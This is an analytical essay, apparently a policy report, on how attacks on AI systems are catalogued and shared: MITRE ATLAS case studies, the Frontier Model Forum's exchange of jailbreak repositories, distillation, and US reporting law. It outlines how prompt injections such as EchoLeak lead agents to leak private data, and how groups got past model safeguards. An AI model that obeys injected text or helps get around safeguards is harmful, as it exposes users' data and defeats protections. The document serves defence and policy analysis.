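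For most prompt injections and jailbreaks, there is no version number to check or package to search for. MITRE's code repositories include versions of the catalogue that software can read, including one in STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat intelligence. But these files contain mostly descriptions in English, so an analyst still has to work out what each attack would look like in her company's own records.

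### Demonstrations and real attacks

MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations". ATLAS has a looser standard. It includes "realistic demonstrations" by security researchers as well as observed attacks, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *MITRE ATLAS*.

MITRE labels each case study as either an incident or an exercise. The first 15 and the latest 26 together include 11 incidents and 30 exercises. One of the exercises is the Brown students' copy of GPT-2, which harmed nobody. According to MITRE, the students built it by modifying Grover, which its makers had released to help defenders.

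The incidents also differ in how much harm they did and in whether AI was the target. Two people in China fooled a tax office's face-recognition system and collected $77 million through fake invoices. In another incident, malware carried a hidden prompt injection aimed at AI malware detectors, but it did not work on any model the security company Check Point tried. The malicious instructions in Amazon Q never ran because of a syntax error. In two more cases, the attackers used a language model to break into ordinary computers, so the model was not the victim. ATT&CK now covers some attacks involving AI too. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 release added AI-related techniques and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

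MITRE reasonably includes demonstrations. If it had waited for criminals to use prompt injection against an office assistant, the catalogue would not have helped the first victims. MITRE also grades the evidence for each technique as Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized, where Feasible means that it has worked in a research setting. These grades matter for the argument over publishing attacks, because ATLAS lists searching published research for known attacks as a technique but grades it only Demonstrated. The listing is therefore not good evidence that criminals commonly do this.

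The grades do not show how often anyone uses a technique. Most of the recent exercises involve prompt injection, but this may only reflect researchers' current interest in it. A bank deciding whether to spend money on preventing face-recognition fraud or prompt injection can't tell from ATLAS which is more likely to cost it money. Counting entries would be misleading, since the tax fraud and a harmless demonstration each count as one case.

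The catalogue's contents also depend on who volunteers entries. Trend Micro describes submitting a case study based on its own research, and Zenity invites others to add to the list of agent attacks it maintains. Both sell security products, so they have a commercial reason to publicise the threats that their products address. This doesn't make the entries wrong, and vendors are often the best placed to write them, but an attack that no vendor sells protection against may take longer to be added.

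The 16 organisations that Cunningham and Dotter thank for contributing to Secure AI include banks, a hospital company and several security firms, but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. These developers can see attacks on their own models that nobody else can. MITRE can include such an attack if the developer describes it publicly, as Anthropic did when it accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Otherwise, MITRE has little information about the attack.

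Victims may be reluctant as well, because a case study normally names the target. MITRE sometimes leaves the name out, calling one target a "Commercial Face Identification Service" and another an "Internal Microsoft Azure Service". The Azure entry spares the victim embarrassment, but it has only a two-sentence summary and no references, so other defenders can learn much less from it than from the long entries on named products.

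### Why a prompt makes a poor signature

Security software has traditionally recognised malware by signatures, such as file fingerprints. An attacker who changes a file to evade them must keep the program working. This takes some care, since most of the VirusTotal variants would not run.

An attacker can easily reword a prompt. If each of ten words can be left alone or replaced with either of two synonyms, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, versions, even without changing the word order or translating the prompt. Some versions will work less well than the original, but the model will still respond to all of them. The attacker can also use another language model to write the variations. Sharing the fingerprint of one version therefore helps defenders block only that version.

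The signature can also become outdated because developers keep replacing their models. MITRE reprints several malicious prompts in full, including one that the security firm HiddenLayer used against Claude in October 2024. MITRE added that case in January 2026, after Anthropic had released several newer models, so the prompt's exact wording was probably the least useful part of the entry to a defender.

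A filter that judges what a request means will stay useful longer than a list of prompts. But developers have reason to keep such filters private, so they cannot share them as freely as banks share network addresses.

Network addresses are also less useful than they were. Check Point demonstrated that malware could receive commands through the public web versions of Grok and Microsoft Copilot. The infected computer then contacts only the AI company's own site, which many employees visit anyway. A security team cannot block that address without blocking the assistant for everyone, and there may be no account to suspend because some of these services don't require a login. In 2025 Microsoft investigated an espionage case that used a similar method. The malware, which Microsoft named SesameOp, received its commands through OpenAI's API.

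### Describing behaviour instead

Attacks that use different prompts often follow the same sequence. EchoLeak, Radware's attack on ChatGPT and the attack on Claude's GitHub tool targeted different companies' products, but in each case the AI system read text written by a stranger, then used its access to collect and leak private information. SafeBreach, another security company, did the same to Google's Gemini with a calendar invitation. A defender who watches for that sequence has a chance of catching all four attacks, as well as new ones that use unfamiliar prompts.

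ATLAS is strongest at showing which steps different attacks share. After the OpenClaw attacks, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), a research centre at MITRE, mapped them onto the catalogue and looked for "chokepoint techniques", steps on which the attackers depended. If several attacks need the same step, blocking it is more useful than blocking any one prompt. One of MITRE's mitigations blocks such a step directly. Once an agent has read untrusted text, the company that runs it can restrict which tools it may use or require the user to confirm its actions.

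But legitimate work looks much the same. People buy an email assistant so that it will read messages from strangers and act on them. If an assistant handles 200 messages a day and uses a tool for a quarter of them, confirming every action means 50 interruptions, and most people would soon click "yes" without reading. MITRE acknowledges the burden of such approvals and suggests matching them to the consequences, so that an agent can do minor tasks freely but needs permission for serious ones. That seems right, though somebody still has to decide which tasks are minor, and forwarding an email can be minor or serious.

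Defenders also need records of what the agent did between reading a message and acting on it, and MITRE recommends logging these steps. A company that runs its own agent can do this, but a customer of a hosted assistant depends on what the vendor chooses to show. Secure AI has also written code that stages a prompt injection against an organisation's own chatbot, and MITRE plans to release the code. Companies could use it to test whether their alarms go off, without waiting for a real attack.

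Attackers' behaviour is harder to use against jailbreaks, because the attacker is the user and there may be nothing to observe except a conversation. ATLAS includes jailbreaks, unlike the CVE list. In one case, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 used stolen customer credentials to reach Microsoft's hosted AI models, and supplied tools that let other people get around the safeguards and make sexual images of celebrities. The customers might have noticed strange activity on their own accounts, but Microsoft was much better placed to see the pattern across all of them. If the group had moved on to another company's models, a description of its methods would have helped that company, and Microsoft would have had to decide whether to share one with a competitor.

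## The Frontier Model Forum and sharing among competitors

Since March 2025, Microsoft has had an agreed way to send such a description to five competitors. Microsoft belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that it founded in 2023 with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. All six have signed a voluntary agreement to tell one another about attacks on their models and dangerous capabilities they find in them. The arrangement resembles a very small ISAC.

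### What the members agreed to share

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, dated 28 March 2025, mentions earlier, more modest efforts in which the Forum alerted researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on attackers. Those publications were available to anyone, but the agreement also lets members exchange information they would rather not publish.

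The agreement covers three kinds of information. "Vulnerabilities, weaknesses, and exploitable flaws" include jailbreaks and poisoned training data. "Threats" are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, so a member might report who is behind an attempt, how they got in, or an indicator of compromise. "Capabilities of concern" are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

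Some of this information is much more awkward to share than the rest. An indicator of compromise mostly reveals something about the attacker, while a jailbreak reveals a weakness in the sender's own product. A report of a capability of concern may reveal what an unreleased model can do, which a competitor would like to know for reasons unrelated to safety.

The agreement therefore limits what a recipient may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an issue brief dated 12 May, lists nine permitted uses. Members may use what they receive to detect threats, monitor for misuse, strengthen safeguards, test models, find vulnerabilities in their own systems and prepare for incidents. They may also use it for safety research, internal safety policies, and training that closes known safety gaps.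 If OpenAI received a collection of Claude jailbreaks, for example, its engineers could generate similar prompts and train GPT models to refuse them, but its sales staff could not show the collection to a customer choosing between the two companies.

These limits are hard to enforce, because an engineer who learns what a rival's model can do can't forget it when she returns to other work. The Forum says it has built legal and technical systems that protect intellectual property and ensure compliance with antitrust law, but it gives few details. Such systems can keep the exchange legal, but members remain subject to antitrust law because competitors can't exempt themselves from it by contract.

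The nine uses do not include passing a warning on to customers or to a government. These limits apply to the company that receives information, not to the one that discovers it. Amazon and Anthropic were both members in June 2026, when the White House learned of Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5. Amazon had found the jailbreak itself, so the limits would not have stopped it from telling officials.

### Sharing, reporting and response

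The Forum's brief distinguishes between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, which people often conflate. Suppose Google finds a jailbreak that gets Gemini to explain how to attack a waterworks' control system. If Google sends the prompt to the other members so they can test their own models, it is sharing information. Such sharing is usually voluntary and continuous, and every participant both gives and receives.

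If criminals then use the jailbreak to cut off a town's water, a law may require Google to notify an authority within a fixed time. This is incident reporting, which goes in one direction and starts only when an event meets a defined threshold. Incident response means containing the damage, such as by closing the criminals' accounts and finding out what else they did. The Forum points out that requiring reports does not give a government people who can act on them.

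The Frontier Model Forum deals with information sharing. In slides for a NIST workshop two days after the brief, it stated that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting. It recommends voluntary channels for near misses and other minor events. It warns governments not to let participation in these channels trigger a duty to report, arguing that companies would then rationally share less.

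That is probably true, because a member that expected every message to reach a regulator would send few. But the advice also suits the members, because a company that has had an embarrassing failure would usually prefer to call it a near miss. Much depends on how precisely the law defines an incident. The Forum wants precise definitions, but it also wants the companies that must report to help write them.

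### What members have exchanged

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, states that members have shared information in all three categories, and mentions security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used the agreement to produce guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, such as a question about how a virus spreads.

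A repository of jailbreaks is more useful to another developer than a single one. A developer with hundreds of examples can try them all on its own model in an afternoon and look for patterns among those that succeed. It is also less likely to train on deliberately mislabelled examples than if it used a public collection, because it knows which company sent the examples.

Members can also share what outsiders tell them. A researcher in Anthropic's biology bounty may not be free to warn OpenAI herself, but Anthropic could send her jailbreak to the other five members the day she submits it. She could not make Anthropic do so, and xAI would not receive the jailbreak because it is not a member.

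In February the Forum said that information from the exchange had supported members' efforts to improve safety and security, and in May that it had led to "concrete" improvements at member firms. It gave no figures and cited no outside check for either claim. Outsiders therefore don't know how many reports members have sent, whether all six contribute, how quickly warnings arrive, or which safeguards have changed as a result. The claims are plausible, since a collection of jailbreaks is useful to someone building a filter, but they come from an organisation whose members benefit from being seen to cooperate on safety.

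### Attempts to copy models

There is better outside evidence that members share information about model copying. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on 6 April that the three companies were using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and it is adversarial when done covertly or against the teacher's terms of service. The researchers who copied Proofpoint's email filter did something similar on a small scale.

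Bloomberg relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, but OpenAI confirmed its own part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to the fuller version of the report in Hindustan Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*.

Pooling information should help companies detect adversarial distillation because individual requests reveal little. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges in its February 2026 issue brief, *Adversarial Distillation*, that people also use every method it describes for harmless purposes. A student who wants worked solutions to difficult physics problems may send much the same request as someone collecting them to train a model. A large number of requests and coordination between accounts are more suspicious. Someone who spreads the requests across three companies looks less suspicious to each of them, unless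 the companies share information.

The members have both a safety reason and a large commercial reason to stop others from copying their models. A model trained on another model's outputs can acquire its abilities without its safeguards, and the developer may then publish the weights. According to one anonymous person cited in the Bloomberg report, US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. The three companies had not shown how much Chinese developers' progress depended on distillation. The Institute for Law & AI has also questioned the common assumption that distillation is theft.

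The agreement says recipients may use threat intelligence only for safety and security. When the threat is copying, that purpose seems hard to separate from protecting sales. If Google closes a suspected copier's account after a warning from OpenAI, for example, it protects both its security and its sales.

### Why each firm would rather receive than send

Each member benefits from the others' reports, but its own reports mostly benefit the recipients. Sharing a report takes up engineers' and lawyers' time, reveals a weakness to competitors, and creates a risk that the report will leak.

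Economists studied the same problem in ordinary computer security more than twenty years ago. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), found that sharing could give firms better security for less money, but that without a further incentive, each firm would try to benefit from the others' efforts while withholding its own information. Gal-Or and Ghose, in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005), were more encouraging about competitors, because in their model sharing is more valuable when customers can easily substitute one firm's product for another's.

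Both papers are about breaches that hurt the firm itself. Model copying fits that description reasonably well, but jailbreaks fit it less well because they mostly harm people who are neither the developer nor its customers. A developer may therefore put less effort into sharing information about jailbreaks than the public would want, even if it judges its own interests perfectly.

An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Two developers, A and B, each know of a different jailbreak that works on both their models. Each developer gains 5 points from learning the other's jailbreak and loses 3 from revealing its own.

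| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −3, B gets 5 |
| A withholds | A gets 5, B gets −3 | Both get 0 |

Whatever B does, A is 3 points better off if it withholds, and the same is true of B. If they decide separately and only once, both will withhold and get nothing, although each would have gained 2 points if both had shared.

Repetition can change this. Suppose that the two developers face the same choice every month, and that each shares until it catches the other withholding and then stops for good. Let δ be the probability that there will be another month. A developer that always shares can expect 2 / (1 − δ) points in total. One that withholds gets 5 points once and, if its rival notices immediately, nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good if

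2 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5,

which requires δ to be at least 0.6. The large AI developers presumably expect to deal with one another for years, so this condition looks easy to meet.

The harder part is noticing. B can't see that A knew about a jailbreak and kept quiet. If B discovers each act of withholding with probability q, the condition becomes

2 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 / (1 − δ(1 − q)).

With δ at 0.9, q has to be at least one-sixth, so reciprocity works only if members can tell fairly often who is withholding information. B might learn that A withheld a jailbreak if the jailbreak becomes public and A's filter turns out to have been blocking it for months, but B could easily miss this.

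Membership rules help by directing the punishment at the company that withholds. If A and B stop sharing altogether, B loses as much as A does, whereas a club can expel one member while the rest keep sharing. With the same numbers, and if telling five companies takes no more effort than telling one, a member of a club of six gets 5 × 5 − 3 = 22 points a month by sharing and 25 by withholding. A member that withholds therefore gains 3 points a month until it is expelled, and then gets 22 fewer a month than if it had kept sharing. A club could also require a minimum number of reports, though members might meet the quota with worthless ones. The Forum describes its agreement as voluntary, and its public accounts mention neither a minimum contribution nor expulsion for failing to contribute.

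Members have much stronger incentives to share reports about copying. A member that reports a suspected copier reveals little about its own weaknesses and helps to hold back a competitor outside the group. If the sender had a net gain from revealing information instead of losing 3 points, withholding would no longer make sense even in a single round. Members' cooperation on copying is therefore unsurprising, and it is only weak evidence that they are equally forthcoming about jailbreaks.

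### Antitrust as an obstacle

In April 2026, companies were still sharing little information about distillation because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed, according to Bloomberg's sources. In testimony to a House subcommittee on 4 June, the Forum's director, Meserole, asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law (*The AI Security Landscape*, 2026). Export controls became a more pressing concern eight days later, when the government used them against Fable 5.

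Existing antitrust guidance is fairly favourable to technical reports. In a 2014 joint statement on cybersecurity, which Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* summarises, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They meant information such as indicators, threat signatures and defensive measures, not prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans.

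Sharing a jailbreak prompt and a description of the filter that stops it is well within what is permitted. Sharing information about "capabilities of concern" is riskier, because news about an unreleased model can reveal a company's plans. Sharing information about attempts to copy a model is difficult because the suspected attackers are customers and sometimes also competitors. If Anthropic tells OpenAI which pattern of requests exposed a copier, that looks like ordinary defence, but an agreement between the two companies to refuse service to the same firm could look like a boycott.

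On 23 July 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff announced a bill to reduce this uncertainty. Banks's office describes it as a narrow antitrust safe harbour that would let AI companies share threat information and coordinate defensive measures in good faith (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) covers theft or distillation by certain foreign countries and entities they control, where this poses a significant threat to national security. It also covers substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It would not cover many jailbreaks, including any that only make a chatbot abusive.

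Companies claiming the protection would bear the burden of proof and would have to give the Justice Department written notice before any coordinated action, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026). Price-fixing, boycotts and dividing up markets would stay illegal. In a release from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026), Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI argues that companies "lose the excuse for staying silent" once they can coordinate without legal risk.

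Current and former antitrust officials doubt that the companies need an exemption. Mondaq quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", by which he meant keeping competitors out. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered a meeting to any developer with a concern. The department was reportedly considering new guidance, and companies can already ask it to review a planned collaboration.

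OpenAI doesn't seem to be waiting for an exemption either. In September its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said it needed no antitrust waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Those talks weren't specifically about exchanging jailbreaks or copiers' accounts, so his remark doesn't quite contradict what Bloomberg's sources said in April. But Forum members had been sharing jailbreak collections under existing law since at least February. Antitrust is a believable reason for caution about sharing information on copying, but a poor reason for withholding a jailbreak. Updated guidance with worked examples would probably be enough to address both cases.

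It is unclear what became of the bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported on 17 September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Bloomberg also reported that month, citing one person, that the defence bill had absorbed the proposal. Neither report shows that the proposal became law.

By then the argument had largely shifted to whether AI companies may agree to slow down. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether an agreement to slow or coordinate releases needs special protection. Such agreements affect what customers can buy and when, so they deserve far more suspicion than sharing a jailbreak does. The two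 questions need separate answers, or objections to slowdown agreements may hold up the sharing of information about attacks.

### Companies and researchers outside the agreement

Most of the people who could use the Forum's exchange can't join it. Zou and colleagues' 2023 attack also worked on smaller open models, whose makers would not receive a warning sent only to the Forum's members. Small developers probably need such warnings more than the members do, since they have fewer people to look for attacks.

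Chinese developers are also outside the Forum. Inviting them would be awkward because members exchange information on how Chinese companies copy American models, and US export controls might forbid some of the sharing. But a jailbreak that gets a Chinese open-weight model to help with a biological weapon endangers people everywhere. A channel limited to warnings about such jailbreaks would avoid most of the commercial difficulties.

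Independent researchers can't examine the shared jailbreaks or check whether members have fixed them. The secrecy also protects members' reputations. If all six companies knew that one member's safeguards failed unusually often, its customers might never find out, and the other five would have some reason to stay quiet because the shared collection includes their failures too.

The Forum's main reply is that people won't be candid without confidentiality. It argues in its brief that sharing depends on trust and quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. It also defends a narrow scope because it wants to connect the teams that build safeguards without sending them many reports that have no clear use. Opening the exchange to hundreds of companies would make it harder to keep a working jailbreak secret.

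This is a good reason to keep the jailbreaks confidential, but it doesn't justify withholding how many reports the Forum's members sent in a year, how many led to a changed safeguard, and how long that typically took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want similar figures for individual developers. The Forum could publish totals for the whole group without identifying the company that failed, and an auditor bound by confidentiality could check them.

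The other reply is that the exchange will grow. In February 2026 the Forum planned a pilot with non-members, beginning with other frontier AI companies. It also hoped to give outsiders some tools that are too sensitive to publish. A small developer, for example, could learn a lot from a private set of test questions without knowing whose model had failed them. In May the Forum said it was working to include other frontier companies and exploring how to share information with governments.

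The Frontier Model Forum had announced no such expansion by September, when a copy of its *Publications* page listed no news of additional participants. Meserole still counted six members in his June testimony, where he advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones. The advice was sensible, though Meserole heads one of those channels. A pilot could have begun without an announcement, but outsiders would be unable to judge it.

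In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that three of the members hoped to launch a separate safety standards body, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says it is modelled on FINRA, the private body that regulates brokers in the United States. A standards body could require its members to report jailbreaks to one another, which would deal with the problem of firms that receive reports without sharing their own. It is not yet known whether this one will, and a body that three large developers set up for themselves would face the same questions about who may join and who checks its work.

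## Government channels for sharing and reporting

In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), but the centre had apparently not opened by December 2026. It might serve organisations that can't join the Frontier Model Forum, such as a hospital that uses an AI assistant or a start-up that trains its own small model. Meanwhile, a company that wants to tell the government about an attack on an AI system can use an email address and a playbook from January 2025, and is protected by a law that Congress has twice allowed to lapse.

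### The planned AI-ISAC

The Action Plan gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the national cyber director's office in the White House, and CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the planned ISAC would be the first for a technology instead of a sector such as banking or water, because the government thinks AI security affects every sector. AI companies would exchange information about threats and brief officials, who could then warn everyone else. The outlet's examples of threats are sophisticated phishing, autonomous malware and vulnerabilities in AI models. Only the last is a weakness in an AI system, while the first two are attacks on ordinary targets that use AI.

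On 3 February 2026, Nick Andersen, who runs the cybersecurity division of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, told reporters that the AI information-sharing centre was still a "pre-decisional memo" with a couple of options. He knew of no launch date. According to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, officials were still discussing how government and industry would share leadership and how to avoid duplicating what companies already had. The administration does not appear to have announced a decision since.

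A private organisation already uses the name AI-ISAC. AI-ISAC's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025), a press release of 22 October, announced a body headquartered at an association of information-sharing organisations in Florida. The body calls itself "the globally trusted platform" for this kind of work, although it had only just launched. The government's centre is separate, and Andersen was still describing it as a draft more than three months later. He also said that the government wanted to get its own centre right so that industry would not feel the need to create "a separate, parallel group". A company looking for the federal AI-ISAC could easily mistake the private one for it.

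### Whether a new centre is needed

IT-ISAC, the ISAC for the technology industry, thinks the government should not create a separate ISAC for AI. Its paper *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools an attacker may use, and that nobody has set up a centre for phishing or customised malware. Companies need to see all their threats together to decide which to deal with first. The existing centres already discuss AI threats, exchange warnings, and have trusted ways of exchanging sensitive information with the government. According to IT-ISAC, federal agencies can already share any intelligence they have about AI threats.

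IT-ISAC is probably right about attacks made with AI, though it has an obvious interest in not having a new rival. A bank needs much the same help with phishing emails written by a language model as with any other phishing emails, and FS-ISAC already provides it.

The argument is weaker for attacks on AI systems. A prompt injection like EchoLeak threatens every organisation that uses the affected product, including hospitals, law firms and water companies, which belong to different ISACs or to none. The developer's staff understand the weakness best, and a single centre could bring the developer and its customers together. The existing centres have discussed working together on AI, but Cybersecurity Dive's *ISACs confront AI's promise and peril for threat intelligence-sharing* describes a proposed working group on using the technology responsibly, not on attacks against it.

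CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that AI companies now have capabilities central to national security and that the country needs to bring them into robust sharing arrangements. That is a good reason to include them, but they could join an existing centre. A new one would have to earn its members' trust before they sent it embarrassing information. A group within IT-ISAC, open to AI developers and to customers from any sector, would probably provide most of the benefit sooner, since the government has already spent more than 16 months on a new centre.

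### What CISA asks companies to send

CISA published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook on 14 January 2025. The 33-page guide covers sharing information with the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), through which the agency works with companies and other governments. Participation is voluntary. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Playbook to Boost AI Cybersecurity Collaboration*, CISA wants to hear about malicious activity against AI systems, suspicious behaviour, incidents and vulnerabilities.

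*CISA Guidebook Enables Cybersecurity Collaboration in AI Community* (Smith, 2025) describes a checklist for reports to the JCDC. A company should explain the incident or weakness, how it was discovered, and which AI systems and users are affected. Suppose a bank discovers that a loan applicant hid instructions in a document and made the bank's AI assistant reveal another customer's details. The bank would describe the hidden instructions, explain how its staff noticed, name the assistant, and email the report to the JCDC.

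The bank can use the Traffic Light Protocol to limit who sees the report. The playbook lists actions that CISA may then take, and the JCDC can coordinate a response among its partners and offer government help. The most useful step here would be to alert the assistant's vendor and other banks that use it. The playbook also lists other places to send information, including ISACs and the National Security Agency's AI Security Center.

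CISA developed the playbook from two tabletop exercises in 2024, in which more than 150 people from government and industry worked through their responses to AI security incidents. Microsoft hosted the first in Virginia. The second, at the headquarters of the data company Scale AI in California, focused on financial services. Such exercises are useful for learning whether people know whom to call, but less useful for learning whether a company would actually report its own failure to a government agency.

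The playbook excludes AI fairness and ethics, and safety risks to human life, health, property or the environment. This is understandable for a cybersecurity agency, but it leaves out some of the most dangerous attacks on AI. The playbook clearly covers reporting the bank's prompt injection to the JCDC, but apparently not a jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon.

It is also unclear how much CISA could do with a large number of reports. Andersen said in February 2026 that the agency was trying to rebuild its depleted staff. In Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (May 2026), former White House cyber coordinator Michael Daniel said CISA lacked "the bench strength" to take its usual part in policy discussions about AI. Daniel was talking about policy, but the same shortage would presumably affect the staff who read incoming reports.

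### The law that protects companies that share

Before a company shares information about an attack, its lawyers will ask whether someone might sue over personal data in the report, whether a journalist might obtain the report through a public-records request, and whether sharing it with a competitor might look like collusion.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (also abbreviated CISA, like the agency) addresses most of these worries. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), the Act lets companies share threat information with one another and with the government, and protects them from liability and antitrust claims when they do. The shared information is exempt from federal and state disclosure laws, but companies must remove personal information from it. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *President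 Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), companies also keep any trade-secret protection and legal privilege they had, and federal agencies may use the information only for cybersecurity purposes.

These protections cover the company that shares information, but offer little to a company whose product someone else reports, as when Amazon reported Fable 5 in June 2026.

### Whether a jailbreak is a "cyber threat indicator"

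The Act protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures. The U.S. Code (2024) defines indicators broadly to include information needed to describe a security vulnerability, a way of exploiting one, "a method of defeating a security control", or a method of tricking a legitimate user into letting an attacker in.

A prompt injection that steals emails fits easily because it involves a vulnerability, a way of exploiting it, and an information system that loses confidential data.

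A jailbreak is harder to classify under US law. It defeats a control, but the law defines security controls as those that protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of an information system or its information. A chatbot's refusal to discuss nerve agents protects people, and the chatbot still works after a jailbreak. The U.S. Code (2021) also excludes from its definition of "cybersecurity threat" any action that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service". A consumer who gets a chatbot to write something its usage policy forbids has arguably only violated such a term.

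Whether a jailbreak counts as an indicator probably depends on what it is for. The Code defines a threat as an action "on or through" an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security of an information system. If a jailbroken model helps someone break into a power company, the attacker has acted through one system to harm another, and the developer has a good argument that the jailbreak is an indicator. The argument fails for a jailbreak that gets a model to help with a biological attack, because no information system is harmed. Developers may therefore be protected when they share a hacking jailbreak but not when they share a biological one, even though the biological one may be more dangerous.

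Attempts to copy a model fall in between. The definition includes unusual patterns of communication that appear designed to gather technical information about a vulnerability. Someone who sends a chatbot a million physics questions is gathering information, but not about a vulnerability. This may be one reason Frontier Model Forum members wanted clearer antitrust guidance even though the Act already has an antitrust exemption.

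The Congressional Research Service points out that the Act does not specifically address AI. Experts made a similar complaint to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), the GAO's report of 20 November says that the Act predates generative AI, which makes AI-specific threats difficult to report. The GAO's report also cites uncertainty about liability as a major reason companies are reluctant to share information about AI tools voluntarily.

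In July 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would add a definition of AI to the Act. This would clarify that an AI model can be an information system, which hardly anyone disputes. Congress would still have to say whether a safeguard against misuse counts as a security control to settle how the Act applies to jailbreaks.

### Two lapses and three extensions

Congress wrote the Act to last ten years, and it expired at the end of September 2025. A funding law restored it on 12 November, but only through 30 January 2026. It lapsed again for three days, until another funding law extended it to 30 September. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) says this extension was retroactive to the original expiry. In September, a stopgap funding bill moved the expiry date to 11 December, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing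 law through December* (2026).

The Act was therefore still in force at the beginning of December 2026, with less than two weeks left to run. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* described another stopgap funding bill as apparently inevitable, but IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* reported that the parties had not agreed on one and were divided over money for the Iran war. Congress has revived or extended the Act through a funding law each time so far, so another short extension seems most likely.

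A longer renewal has stalled in Congress. The defence bill that the House passed in July would extend the Act through 2035, and 35 business associations have asked Congress to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. But a Senate vote to start debate on its own defence bill failed, 50 to 46. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, wants any long renewal to bar officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Senators Gary Peters and Mike Rounds have pushed for a ten-year renewal without that condition. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the defence bill's future uncertain.

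The lapses don't seem to have done much damage. About a month into the first one, Andersen said that sharing was holding steady (The Record, *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says*). Daniel, who now leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies exchange threat intelligence, said in October 2026 that he had not seen much change without a long-term extension.

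Both men are well placed to know, but they saw only short gaps. While the Act was lapsed, senators introduced a bill to protect companies retroactively, so a lawyer could reasonably guess that Congress would cover anything shared in the meantime. Companies might behave differently if Congress let the Act expire permanently. Established exchanges, where people know each other and have contracts in place, also seem likely to survive a gap more easily than a new one can get started. The planned AI-ISAC would be asking AI developers to sign up for the first time under a law that might expire within weeks.

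### ANCHOR-CI

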